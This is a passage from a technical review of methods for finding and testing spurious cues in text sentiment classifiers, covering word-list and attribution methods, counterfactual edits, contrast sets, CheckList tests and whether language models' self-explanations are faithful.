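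Wang and Culotta measured how often the word classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one, where chance is 50%. It did so 77.6% of the time for film reviews and 65.7% for Kindle reviews. A word classifier trained on Kindle words reached 74.1% on film words, and one trained on film words reached 69.9% on Kindle words. Someone with a new dataset might therefore be able to reuse existing labels instead of collecting new ones, though this evidence comes from only two kinds of review.

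At these rates, a list of suspected cues will contain many mistakes. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to words that occur too rarely to find good matches. Names are often this rare. Removing the suspected cues also gradually lowered overall performance, because they helped more often than not.

### Tracing a prediction to training reviews

Highlights show only words in the review being classified. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* looks for the source of the shortcut in the training data. It first finds the training reviews that most influenced a given prediction, using either the similarity between the classifier's internal representations of each training review and the new one, or a gradient-based estimate of influence. It then scores the words in those training reviews.

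To get a list, the method takes the most and least influential 10% of the training reviews, picks the top-scoring word in each review, and counts which words are picked most often. A variant fits a logistic regression to distinguish the most influential training reviews from the least influential, and lists the words with the largest weights.

The researchers tested this on 100 IMDB reviews that contained a rating. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five listed words:

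| Source of the words | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| the review itself | 64% | 78% | not applicable |
| similar training reviews | 84% | 53% | 99% |
| training reviews with high estimated influence | 98% | 78% | 48% |

The best combinations nearly always listed a rating, but others did worse than ordinary highlights. Logistic regression was the best choice with one way of finding training reviews and the worst with the other. The researchers could identify the good combinations because they knew what to look for, but a developer searching for an unknown cue would lack that knowledge.

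Reversing the ratings changed well under half of the labels, so a hit rate of 99% also does not mean that ratings decided 99% of them. A method that uses training reviews can list a cue the classifier has learned even if that cue did not determine the prediction in question. This makes the method useful for compiling a list of cues but less useful for explaining a single label.

The nine graduate students in the study identified 47.0% of the planted words with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients, and 3.7% when they saw only influential training reviews. Most gave up early when they had only the reviews, presumably because they had to guess what a set of long reviews had in common. The combined method also led them to try more texts of their own on the classifier, which may explain part of its advantage.

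The main requirement is a suitable set of reviews to explain. All 100 test reviews contained a rating, and the students saw only reviews that the classifier got wrong because the planted words no longer predicted the label. The researchers call this dependence on the choice of reviews the biggest caveat of their approach. Ordinary held-out reviews, where cues mostly help the classifier, may contain too few misleading cases for them to stand out.

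The paper includes one search for cues that were not known in advance, using tweets labelled for toxicity. Pooling ordinary highlights from misclassified tweets turned up punctuation and words such as "you". Masking these tokens changed between 7% and 14% of the predictions for tweets that contained them, compared with 1.8% for a random token. A pooled list can therefore lead to a cue that nobody had named beforehand.

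### Phrases as rules

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) looks for phrases instead of single words and writes each result as a rule, such as "the best movie → positive". The method first collects all phrases that occur often in the training texts. For full film reviews, these are phrases of 4 to 10 tokens that occur at least 20 times.

It then keeps the phrases that correlate with the classifier's predictions. The measure is a normalised form of PMI that runs from −1 to 1:

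log(P(label | phrase) / P(label)) / −log P(phrase and label)

If a phrase appears in 100 of 1,000 reviews, the classifier predicts 70 of those 100 to be positive, and half of all its predictions are positive, the phrase scores 0.34 / 2.66 ≈ 0.13. A phrase scores 1 if it appears in every review with a given predicted label and in no others.

The last step tests whether the phrase itself influences the classifier. The method inserts the phrase into passages that the classifier scores as neutral and keeps the rule if the average probability of the label stays above 0.7. On film reviews, the correlation step reduced 350 frequent phrases to 228, and the insertion step reduced those to 154. On SST-2, the count fell from 125 to 67 and then to 17.

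Zhang and colleagues planted eight short phrases, four for each label, at the start of training texts. They varied how many texts contained a phrase and how consistently the phrase went with its label. The table gives the share of the eight phrases that the method recovered:

| Dataset | 20% of texts, 60% consistent | 80% of texts, 60% consistent | 20% of texts, 90% consistent | 80% of texts, 90% consistent |
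|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 film sentences | 0% | 0% | 50% | 62% |
| MultiRC | 12% | 12% | 88% | 100% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 38% | 38% | 62% | 100% |

Only the first two rows concern sentiment. MultiRC, which produced the 100% detection rate in the paper's summary, consists of reading-comprehension questions, and CLIMATE-FEVER consists of claims about climate change. The method recovered all eight phrases from full film reviews in the strongest setting, but a phrase in 80% of the training texts is a far more obvious cue than a director's name. The low figures for inconsistent phrases are harder to interpret because the classifier may not have learned those phrases.

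On unaltered film data, the rules for BERT included "because he's → negative" and "this film → negative", and on SST-2 they included "in its → positive". A reader would probably not have guessed any of these. Some other rules are less clearly spurious. Zhang and colleagues call "don't even" an incorrect shortcut to a negative label, but the phrase often introduces a complaint.

The insertion step cannot settle such cases, because a genuine phrase passes the same test as a spurious one. "The best movie", for example, should make a neutral passage positive. Inserting phrases also produces broken text, such as "this part 't seem to breathtaking", and a classifier may react strangely to it. Zhang and colleagues leave the final judgement to people. When four machine-learning developers judged the rules for an older network trained on SST-2, they agreed on which rules were wrong no more than would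 be expected by chance. Many of those rules were fragments like "n't → negative", which are hard to judge without a sentence around them.

### What the methods require

| Method | Human judgement | Data beyond the training set | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | to sort the finished list | none | none |
| Wang and Culotta | 200–300 labelled words, possibly from another domain | none | word weights or another importance score |
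| Wang and colleagues | to check the finished list | texts from a second domain, and sources of synonyms | attention weights or gradients, and predictions |
| Combined attribution | to sort the finished list | reviews in which the cue appears, preferably misleadingly | gradients and internal representations |
| DISCO | to sort the finished rules | none | predictions only |

A company that buys a classifier as an online service can use DISCO only if it also has the training texts or a similar collection. If it has full access to the classifier and reviews from several domains, comparing datasets takes little work and can find brand names and product words. Plain word counts would be a better start for finding written ratings, since they keep words that several datasets share.

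All five methods depend on people to decide whether a word is spurious. In Wang and Culotta's method, people label words at the beginning, while the other methods leave the decision until the end. Judging a list of 50 words takes far less time than reading highlights in 25,000 reviews, but people can still wrongly reject a word whose connection with the label is real, as participants did with "fit".

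These lists also consist of words and phrases, so a cue such as writing style would at best appear as scattered fragments. Some methods group the evidence differently. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, found that spurious correlations cause unrelated words to cluster together inside a classifier, and detect suspect tokens from their neighbours. A tool described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks a classifier's internal features by their relation to its predictions. Its examples, from news articles, include a feature that responds to the first number in a sports score. For audio, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, group sounds that recur across many explanations, and found that one classifier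 relied on laughter to detect applause. The short programs that Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model write can also describe more than a single word.

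## How can one prove that a classifier uses a cue?

A word suspected of being a spurious cue may have no influence on a particular classifier. Proving that it does requires a counterfactual edit, which changes the word and leaves the rest of the review as it was. MiCE also edits reviews, but it searches for any edit that flips the label rather than testing a word chosen in advance.

In the invented sentence "Spielberg has made a wonderful film", a tester could replace either the director's name or the adjective. A classifier that relies on the name can fail both tests, but only failing the first shows that the name affects the prediction. If the prediction stays positive after "wonderful" becomes "dreadful", the name may be responsible, or the classifier may never have learned "dreadful".

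### Film reviews that people rewrote

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews. The new text had to fit the opposite label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. The workers spent about five minutes on each review and produced 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews. Some edits replaced an adjective, while others added a qualifier, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

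The researchers then trained several classifiers of the time and tested them on 488 original reviews and their rewritten versions. The SVM (support vector machine) in the table is a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word, and the Bi-LSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions.

| Training reviews | SVM: original / rewritten | Bi-LSTM: original / rewritten | BERT: original / rewritten |
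|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them rewritten | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

A classifier that used only the words the workers had not changed would give both versions of a review the same label, so it would be right about only one of them. If it scored 80% on the originals, it would score 20% on the rewritten reviews. A classifier that used only the edited words could do equally well on both. The SVM's 51% is about halfway between these extremes. BERT's accuracy fell by only five points. Kaushik and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its pretraining on much more text.

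Part of the drop on the rewritten reviews is probably unrelated to cues. A classifier that weighs single words cannot capture the meaning of "supposed to be fantastic", whatever else is in the review. The rewritten reviews also read differently from the originals, and a BERT model could tell the two apart 77.3% of the time.

Another experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained classifiers on the remaining text. On complete original reviews, the SVM then reached 57.8% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining text predicts the label slightly. BERT learned nothing useful from it (49.2%). The SVM trained on the original reviews gave "romantic" a large positive weight and "horror" a large negative weight.

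Training on both the original and rewritten reviews removes such correlations because each rewrite reverses the label. Suppose "horror" occurs in 40 positive and 60 negative reviews, and the workers never change it. The rewrites add 60 positive and 40 negative reviews containing the word, for a total of 100 of each, so it no longer predicts the label.

Ratings are an exception. In a review containing the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", the worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Changing the rating was reasonable because the old one would have contradicted the new text. But where workers did this, a classifier that uses only the rating passes the test, and training on the pairs doesn't stop it from relying on the rating, though it does remove the link between "horror" and the label.

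### Why training on edits helps less than hoped

When trained on 3,400 reviews, BERT was more accurate with the mixed set than with the same number of originals alone on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), explain why this approach can fall short as a general remedy for cues.

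They represent a review as a list of numbers, some for genuine features and some for cues, and an edit as a second list added to the first. An ideal edit has zeros for all the cues, so it changes only genuine features. The difficulty arises when a review has several genuine features and the editor changes only a few of them, as people looking for the smallest possible change are likely to do.

An invented example with an additive classifier shows the effect. The word "moving" occurs as praise in 100 positive and 20 negative reviews, which gives it a weight of ln(100/20) ≈ 1.61. The workers keep the word in 60 of the positive reviews when they edit them to be negative, and in all 20 of the negative reviews when they edit them to be positive. In the original and edited reviews together, the word occurs in 120 positive and 80 negative reviews, so its weight falls to ln(120/80) ≈ 0.41. Training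 on both sets treats real praise much like "horror", only because the workers changed other words instead.

Kaushik and colleagues gave each IMDB review to two workers to edit and compared the positions each had changed. On average, only 25.5% of the positions changed by at least one worker were changed by both, and in the longest reviews only 16.2%. So one worker usually left unchanged much of what the other edited.

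One response is to make larger edits, as Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) did in *NeuroCounterfactuals* by having a language model rewrite each document more loosely and with more varied wording. Adding these versions to the training data improved sentiment classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, in some settings more than human edits did. This fits Joshi and He's account, since a larger edit is likely to alter more of the genuine features.

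### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) take up the idea of rewritten reviews, but only for testing. They recommend that the people who build a dataset edit some of its test examples themselves, usually so that the label changes. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The editors should not look at a classifier's answers while they work, because edits made that way would target that classifier's weaknesses.

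Three researchers made their own edits to the same 488 IMDB test reviews to reverse their sentiment. In one, a writer who had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy". BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited reviews. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on a sample of the edited reviews, so the edits did not make the reviews harder to understand. These reviews are therefore better evidence than the crowd workers' reviews that strange wording does not explain the drop.

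The researchers also report consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier labels every version correctly. For BERT it was 77.8%. Since BERT was right on 93.8% and 84.2% of the two versions, its consistency could be no lower than about 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%. The reported figure matches that minimum, allowing for rounding, so BERT was almost never wrong about both versions of a review. Because the two versions have opposite labels, being wrong about just one means giving both the same label. BERT's prediction therefore stayed the same in roughly 22% of pairs, even though the edit had reversed the opinion.

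Something in those reviews outweighed the edit, perhaps a name, a genre, or praise that the editor had left in, but the test does not identify it. Gardner and colleagues also stress that a contrast set can expose failures but cannot rule them out. A classifier that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody thought of.

### Swapping names and places

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offer a cheaper way to produce many tests. Their tool, CheckList, generates short sentences from templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", or makes automatic changes to existing texts. It supports three kinds of test:

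- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known label, such as "The food is not poor."
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the prediction more positive.

The researchers applied it to the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as they were in late 2019, and to BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST-2. The texts for the invariance tests were tweets to airlines. A classifier failed on a tweet if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The failure rates, in percent, were:

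| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one place for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| one person's name for another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| neutral words for other neutral words | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| random web addresses or user names added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

Ribeiro and colleagues rightly present the changes of place and name as failures, but they are weak evidence of a shortcut. For all five systems, changing a person's name flipped fewer predictions than replacing words like "the" with "our". Changing a place flipped more predictions than that replacement only for Google and Amazon, and not by much. The table mainly shows that these classifiers were easily disturbed. A test for a cue needs a control edit of about the same size, and changing the cue has to flip more predictions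 than the control edit does.

Averages over random names can also miss a cue. If a classifier reacts strongly only to the name Spielberg, that name will hardly affect a failure rate calculated over thousands of swaps. Testing one word at a time, and checking whether it consistently pushes predictions in one direction, avoids this problem. With the template "I am a {group} {noun}", one of the two research models always predicted a negative label when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and a positive one when it was Asian or straight. Random fragility would not produce such a consistent pattern.

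The functionality tests found failures that ordinary accuracy did not reveal. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The commercial services failed on at least 90% of these. RoBERTa failed on only 7.2%, so closely related networks need not share a weakness.

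### Regrouping the test set

A developer who has no edits can still sort existing test reviews by cue and label. In this invented test set of 1,000 reviews, most positive reviews contain some cue and most negative ones do not:

| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, with the cue | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| negative, without the cue | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| positive, without the cue | 50 | 25 | 50% |
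| negative, with the cue | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| all | 1,000 | 914 | 91.4% |

Overall accuracy looks good because the cue helps on 90% of the reviews. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, is 50%. If the four groups were equally common in new data, the classifier would be right 73% of the time.

Real gaps can be as large. Ravuru and Srivastava sorted online comments labelled for toxicity into 16 groups, by label and by which of eight identities each comment mentioned. Their BERT classifier was 92.6% accurate on average and 59.0% accurate in its worst group. Retraining only its last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy to 91.0%.

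Small groups make the measure noisy. With 50 reviews and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 400 reviews. With many groups, the classifier will also do badly on one of them by chance.

A classifier can have low accuracy in a group for reasons other than the cue. A negative review that contains the word "superb" is probably a mixed review, and mixed reviews are hard to classify with or without that word. Regrouping also suits product categories much better than ratings. If the written rating nearly always agrees with the stored stars, there are very few reviews where they disagree, and those may be labelling errors or jokes.

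### Proposing and testing cues automatically

All these tests require a person to think of the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues in unaltered reviews with UNMASK, a method that uses a language model to suggest them. Unlike comparing two datasets, this method does not need a second kind of text.

GPT-4o writes each pattern it proposes as a rule in code. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks each rule's output on sample texts and sends faulty rules back for correction. The method then merges rules that have similar descriptions and match mostly the same texts.

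The statistical filter is then run on 5,000 training texts, split into two parts. A rule must be significantly associated with a label in both parts, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The filter can also drop rules that match over 90% of a label's texts or predict the label less than 35% of the time. The remaining rules are ranked by a mix of odds ratio, coverage and precision, and the top ten go forward.

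The method then examines the classifier in two steps. It takes texts in which the pattern is present but the label is the opposite one, for example negative reviews with "superb", and checks whether the classifier predicts "positive" more often there than in negative reviews without the word. For rules that pass, GPT-4o edits the pattern out of texts, the rule's code confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label still fits. For each accepted pair, the measured shift is

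Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where the label is the one the pattern goes with. The method concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average shift is a fall of more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

These are some of the opinion-word rules that the method kept for IMDB and SST-2:

| Dataset | Words in the rule | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's texts |
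|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | stupid, crap, sucks, terrible | negative | 6.67 | 23.0% |
| IMDB | bad, worst, terrible | negative | 4.88 | 48.7% |
| IMDB | superb, excellent, wonderful | positive | 5.26 | 17.9% |
| IMDB | favorite, favorites | positive | 5.67 | 6.4% |
| SST-2 | not enough, too much, less than and similar | negative | 14.51 | 0.8% |
| SST-2 | best, terrific, perfect and similar | positive | 4.93 | 2.2% |
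| SST-2 | great, excellent, fine and similar | positive | 3.90 | 2.9% |

Because the rules are code, a reader can catch their mistakes. For example, the rule for "favorite" is also supposed to require a negative word. But it accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside "know", so almost any long review meets this condition.

BERT did not depend on any of the 13 rules that matched enough texts for the edits, and the average shifts were far below the threshold.

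### Did the test clear the classifier?

Ravuru and Srivastava, who had expected this result, describe the words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore. This overstates the result, since words such as "superb" and "terrible" express sentiment and a good sentiment classifier would use them. As a check, they removed the directions associated with the eight rules from the IMDB classifier's internal numbers. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, and they explain that the removal destroyed information the task depends on.

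The better explanation is that an accepted edit had to preserve the review's sentiment. The result therefore shows that BERT can classify the review without those particular words when the rest of it still expresses the same opinion, but the words may still influence the prediction.

In the toxicity results, the strongest of the ten "spurious" patterns was a set of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so the test can find large effects for genuine features too. It can prove that a classifier uses a pattern, but people still have to decide whether using it is a mistake.

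The null result does not conflict with the earlier evidence that some film-review classifiers respond to ratings, because none of the rules concerned ratings or names. A simple rule could detect a rating such as "7/10", but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot cover topic and style, because no simple rule can describe them.

Even for the words it covers, the result may not hold for networks other than this BERT model. On the sentence-pair task, RoBERTa was found to rely on only six of the ten patterns, compared with BERT's nine. One pattern failed the test for both networks, but that doesn't prove that they ignore it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that passed. But there were only 27 usable pairs, and the researchers calculate that such a test had about a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large.

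### Effects that disappear among other evidence

A small shift can also result from redundancy, which affects edits for the same reason that it affects the removal of a rationale. Suppose an additive classifier gives every positive word a weight of 2. The effect of adding one such word to a review then depends on how many others are already there:

| Other positive words | Probability of "positive" without the word | With the word | Difference in points |
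|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 0.2 |

The classifier uses the word the same way in every row, changing the log-odds by 2, but a test with a threshold of 3 points would find an effect only in the first two rows and not in the last two. An enthusiastic IMDB review with a dozen words of praise would fall below the last row, so the test would miss the effect there too. A tester who has access to probabilities should therefore convert them to log-odds.

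Log-odds do not help if a neural network really does respond less to a tenth compliment than to a first. A more general solution is to test in both directions. Removing a feature from reviews that contain it tests whether the feature is necessary for the classifier's prediction, and inserting it into a neutral text tests whether it is sufficient. These tests apply to the classifier the same probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that separate "not" from "Titanic". A rating may be unnecessary for the prediction in a glowing review but sufficient to decide it in a lukewarm one. Only a feature that has no effect in either test is a good candidate for being ruled out as a cue, and then only for the kinds of text tested.

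Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, study a related question about the data, namely how much a word itself affects a review's sentiment. In IMDB, reviews with the word "love" have an 18.4% higher chance of being positive. Some of that difference must come from the surrounding words, because "love" also appears near words like "romance". Their network predicts each review's sentiment with and without "love", adding the word at the start or masking it. A second output learns to weight the reviews to correct for the surrounding words. The estimated effect of "love" itself is only 2.9%.

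To check the method, Frees and Pollack planted the word "artichoke" in reviews and flipped labels so that they knew its true effect, and they report accurate estimates. Real words are harder to test because the method assumes that similar reviews exist with and without the word, and they concede that long reviews violate this. The 2.9% also averages over different uses of the word, such as "I loved this" and "the girl he loves", and it describes the label in the data, not the behavior of any classifier. It could still serve as a benchmark. If a classifier's predicted probability of a positive label rises by 15 points whenever "love" appears in an otherwise neutral plot summary, the classifier is probably giving the word too much weight.

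### A test for ratings and a test for categories

For a rating cue, edits are the right tool, because natural reviews rarely contradict their own ratings. A developer could proceed in this order:

1. Decide whether the label means the stored stars or the opinion in the text, and whether future texts will contain ratings. The remaining steps measure reliance, and this decision determines whether reliance is a fault.
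2. Write a rule that finds ratings in held-out reviews, and read a sample of what it finds. A careless rule will also pick up "24/7" and "9/11".
3. Make three copies of each review. Delete the rating in one, reverse it in another ("7/10" to "3/10"), and in the third change some other number, such as the film's running time. Reliance on the rating shows up as a larger change in log-odds from the reversal than from the running time.
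4. Add "9/10" to some lukewarm reviews that have no rating and "2/10" to others. Add a neutral sentence to further copies as a control.
5. Have people reverse the opinion in the words and leave the rating alone, which is what the crowd workers in the IMDB experiment did not do. A prediction that stays with the rating shows that the rating outweighs the rest of the review.
6. Report the number of reviews with each result. With 200 reviews and 40% of labels flipped, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points.

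For a category cue, regrouping comes first, since every category normally has reviews with both labels. The earlier invented data, in which 80% of kitchen reviews and 40% of toy reviews are positive, can serve as the example:

1. Count the share of positive reviews in each category of the training data.
2. Sort held-out reviews by category and label, with a few hundred in the smallest group. A classifier that leans on the shares will do worst on negative kitchen reviews and positive toy reviews.
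3. Train the same kind of classifier on equally many reviews with equal shares, and test it on the same groups. If they are just as hard for the new classifier, the shares were not the reason. Someone who only rents the classifier has to skip this step.
4. Write lukewarm sentences that mean the same for either category, such as "The blender does the job", and replace every word that identifies the product. "Blender" to "doll" is the test and "blender" to "toaster" is the control. Use several products from each category.
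5. Compare the change in log-odds across sentences. The odds of a positive review are 4 to 1 for kitchenware and 2 to 3 for toys, so a classifier that has fully learned them should shift by about ln 6 ≈ 1.79 whatever the sentence. If the shift appears only next to words like "quiet" or "minutes", the category is changing what those words imply, and the classifier may be right to let it.

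## Do language models' own explanations reveal cues?

A large language model can label a review and then explain the label. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT labels a sentence about a *Lord of the Rings* film as positive and quotes three phrases as signs of admiration: "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth". The first two express an opinion, but the third names the story's setting, so it looks like a spurious cue.

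An explanation that quotes "Middle-earth" does not show that ChatGPT uses the word as a shortcut, because the quoted phrases may not have affected the label. A highlighting method computes its scores from the classifier's outputs or gradients, and in a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected words. A language model instead generates its explanation by predicting each token from the preceding text. That text includes the review and the label, so the model can produce sensible reasons for the label whether or not they affected it. If the prompt asks for the reasons first, the label can depend on them, but it can also depend on other parts of the review because the model still processes all of it.

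### Cues in the prompt

Users often put a few labelled examples in the prompt to show the model what they want. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model picks up cues from prompts of only four examples, even though its parameters stay the same. They added a trigger to the end of the examples with one label, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." Then they added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that judged only the sentiment would label these reviews as accurately as it did without the trigger.

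The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews and the drop in percentage points when the trigger is misleading.

| Model | SST-2: ordinary accuracy | Drop, word | Drop, sentence | Product reviews: ordinary accuracy | Drop, word | Drop, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 52.4 | 2.0 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 8.6 | 49.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
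| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

Two controls suggest that the link between trigger and label caused the drops. Adding triggers only to the examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and adding them only to the test reviews changed it by less than 4.

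Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The largest OPT model has the biggest drop of its family in three of the four columns but the smallest in the last, and the three smaller OPT models show no steady trend. GPT-2 base was barely above chance on ordinary reviews, so its small drops on SST-2 are not a sign of robustness.

A prompt with four examples leaves open which rule the user has in mind. If every positive example ends with "This is a shortcut." and no negative one does, a rule based on that sentence fits the examples as well as one based on sentiment. This ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because in prompts with eight examples, a trigger in just one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in half of them. A classifier that only added up the evidence would have shown a larger drop when half the examples had the trigger.

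Choosing examples that gave better accuracy on ordinary reviews did not help. Writing the examples for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also misled the models. However, LIME could pick out a trigger word when the researchers masked tokens in the prompt. A developer who uses example prompts should therefore highlight the examples as well as the review.

GPT-2 (2019) and OPT (2022) are far weaker than current models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how easily those would pick up a cue from a few examples. Newer studies mostly concern cues from training data. For example, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on skewed restaurant categories.

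*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for such cues that needs no retraining. A second model rewrites each text with the cue changed, and the final answer is a weighted average of the predictions for the rewritten texts. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive with "7/10" and 40% with "3/10". With equal weights, the answer is 65% whichever rating the reviewer wrote. The best weights depend on the training data, which the user of a finished model usually can't see, though the paper gives conditions under which the model's own token probabilities are enough. The user also has to know the cue already, so it matters whether the model's explanations could identify it.

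### A score for every word

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from SST, the dataset from which SST-2 is drawn, and score each word from −1 to 1. One prompt asked for the scores first and another asked for the label first. For comparison, they scored the words with LIME and by deleting them one at a time, querying ChatGPT again for each altered sentence. LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence, while ChatGPT gave its own scores along with the label. But asking for scores lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 92% to 88% when the label came first and to 85% when the scores came first.

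ChatGPT's scores did about as well as the other two methods on the usual tests of faithfulness, but all three did poorly, so this is weak evidence that the scores are faithful. Deleting the word ranked highest by ChatGPT changed the label in 16% of sentences when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and in 7% when it gave the label first. For the word ranked highest by single deletions, the figures were 18% and 14%.

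The cause is partly that ChatGPT hardly reacted to missing words. It gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a score of 0.90. After the researchers deleted everything except "One of the", "movies" and some punctuation, the score was still 0.80, perhaps because ChatGPT inferred the missing praise. When the scores came first, deleting a single word left the prediction unchanged for 82.6% of words. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they relied on the round numbers it wrote out as text, which may have hidden small changes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The three methods also differed strongly on which words mattered.

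There is also more direct evidence that the scores are partly imitation. When the prompt included sentences with invented scores, ChatGPT reused those scores for the same words. For example, "great" had a score of 0.825 in one of these sentences, and ChatGPT gave it exactly 0.825 in a new sentence.

ChatGPT's scores for names could change depending on whether it gave the scores or the label first, which is a problem for someone looking for cues. In a sentence that began "Ford deserves to be remembered at Oscar time", it gave "Ford" 0.5 and "Oscar" 0 when the scores came first, but "Ford" 0.2 and "Oscar" 0.5 when the label came first. Both sets of scores could be right, since a different prompt can make the same model work differently. Replacing "Ford" with another name under each prompt would show whether the name mattered, but the study did not do this.

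### Removing the quoted words and asking again

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests models' explanations without using numerical scores. A model first labels a review, then lists the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. The researchers replace those words with "REDACTED" and ask for the label again, allowing the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". If the model can still classify the review, the explanation fails, because the remaining words were enough to determine the sentiment.

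The second question has to go into a new chat, because otherwise the earlier conversation could influence the answer. The researchers also used only reviews that the model had labelled correctly in the first place. They tested two other kinds of explanation in the same way. In one, the model blanks out the important words itself. In the other, it edits the review to reverse the sentiment, and the explanation passes if the label changes accordingly. These were the results on IMDB reviews:

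| Explanation | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| list of important words | Mistral 7B, far ahead of the rest | Llama 2 70B, and especially Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B |
| review with the important words blanked out | Falcon 40B | Llama 2 70B |
| review edited to reverse the sentiment | Llama 2 and Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B and 40B |

A user could not have predicted this pattern from a model's size or its success with another kind of explanation. Rewording the requests to Llama 2 70B made little difference, so one unlucky prompt probably did not cause its failures. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not generally trust such explanations, although they note that a failed test does not prove a model cannot explain itself.

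The redaction test could catch a hidden cue. Suppose a review contains "wonderful" and "7/10", and the model relies on the rating but lists only "wonderful" in its explanation. Redacting "wonderful" leaves the rating in place, so the model still answers "positive" and the explanation fails the test. But an explanation of a full IMDB review could also fail because the model left out some of the praise, and the test does not distinguish the two cases.

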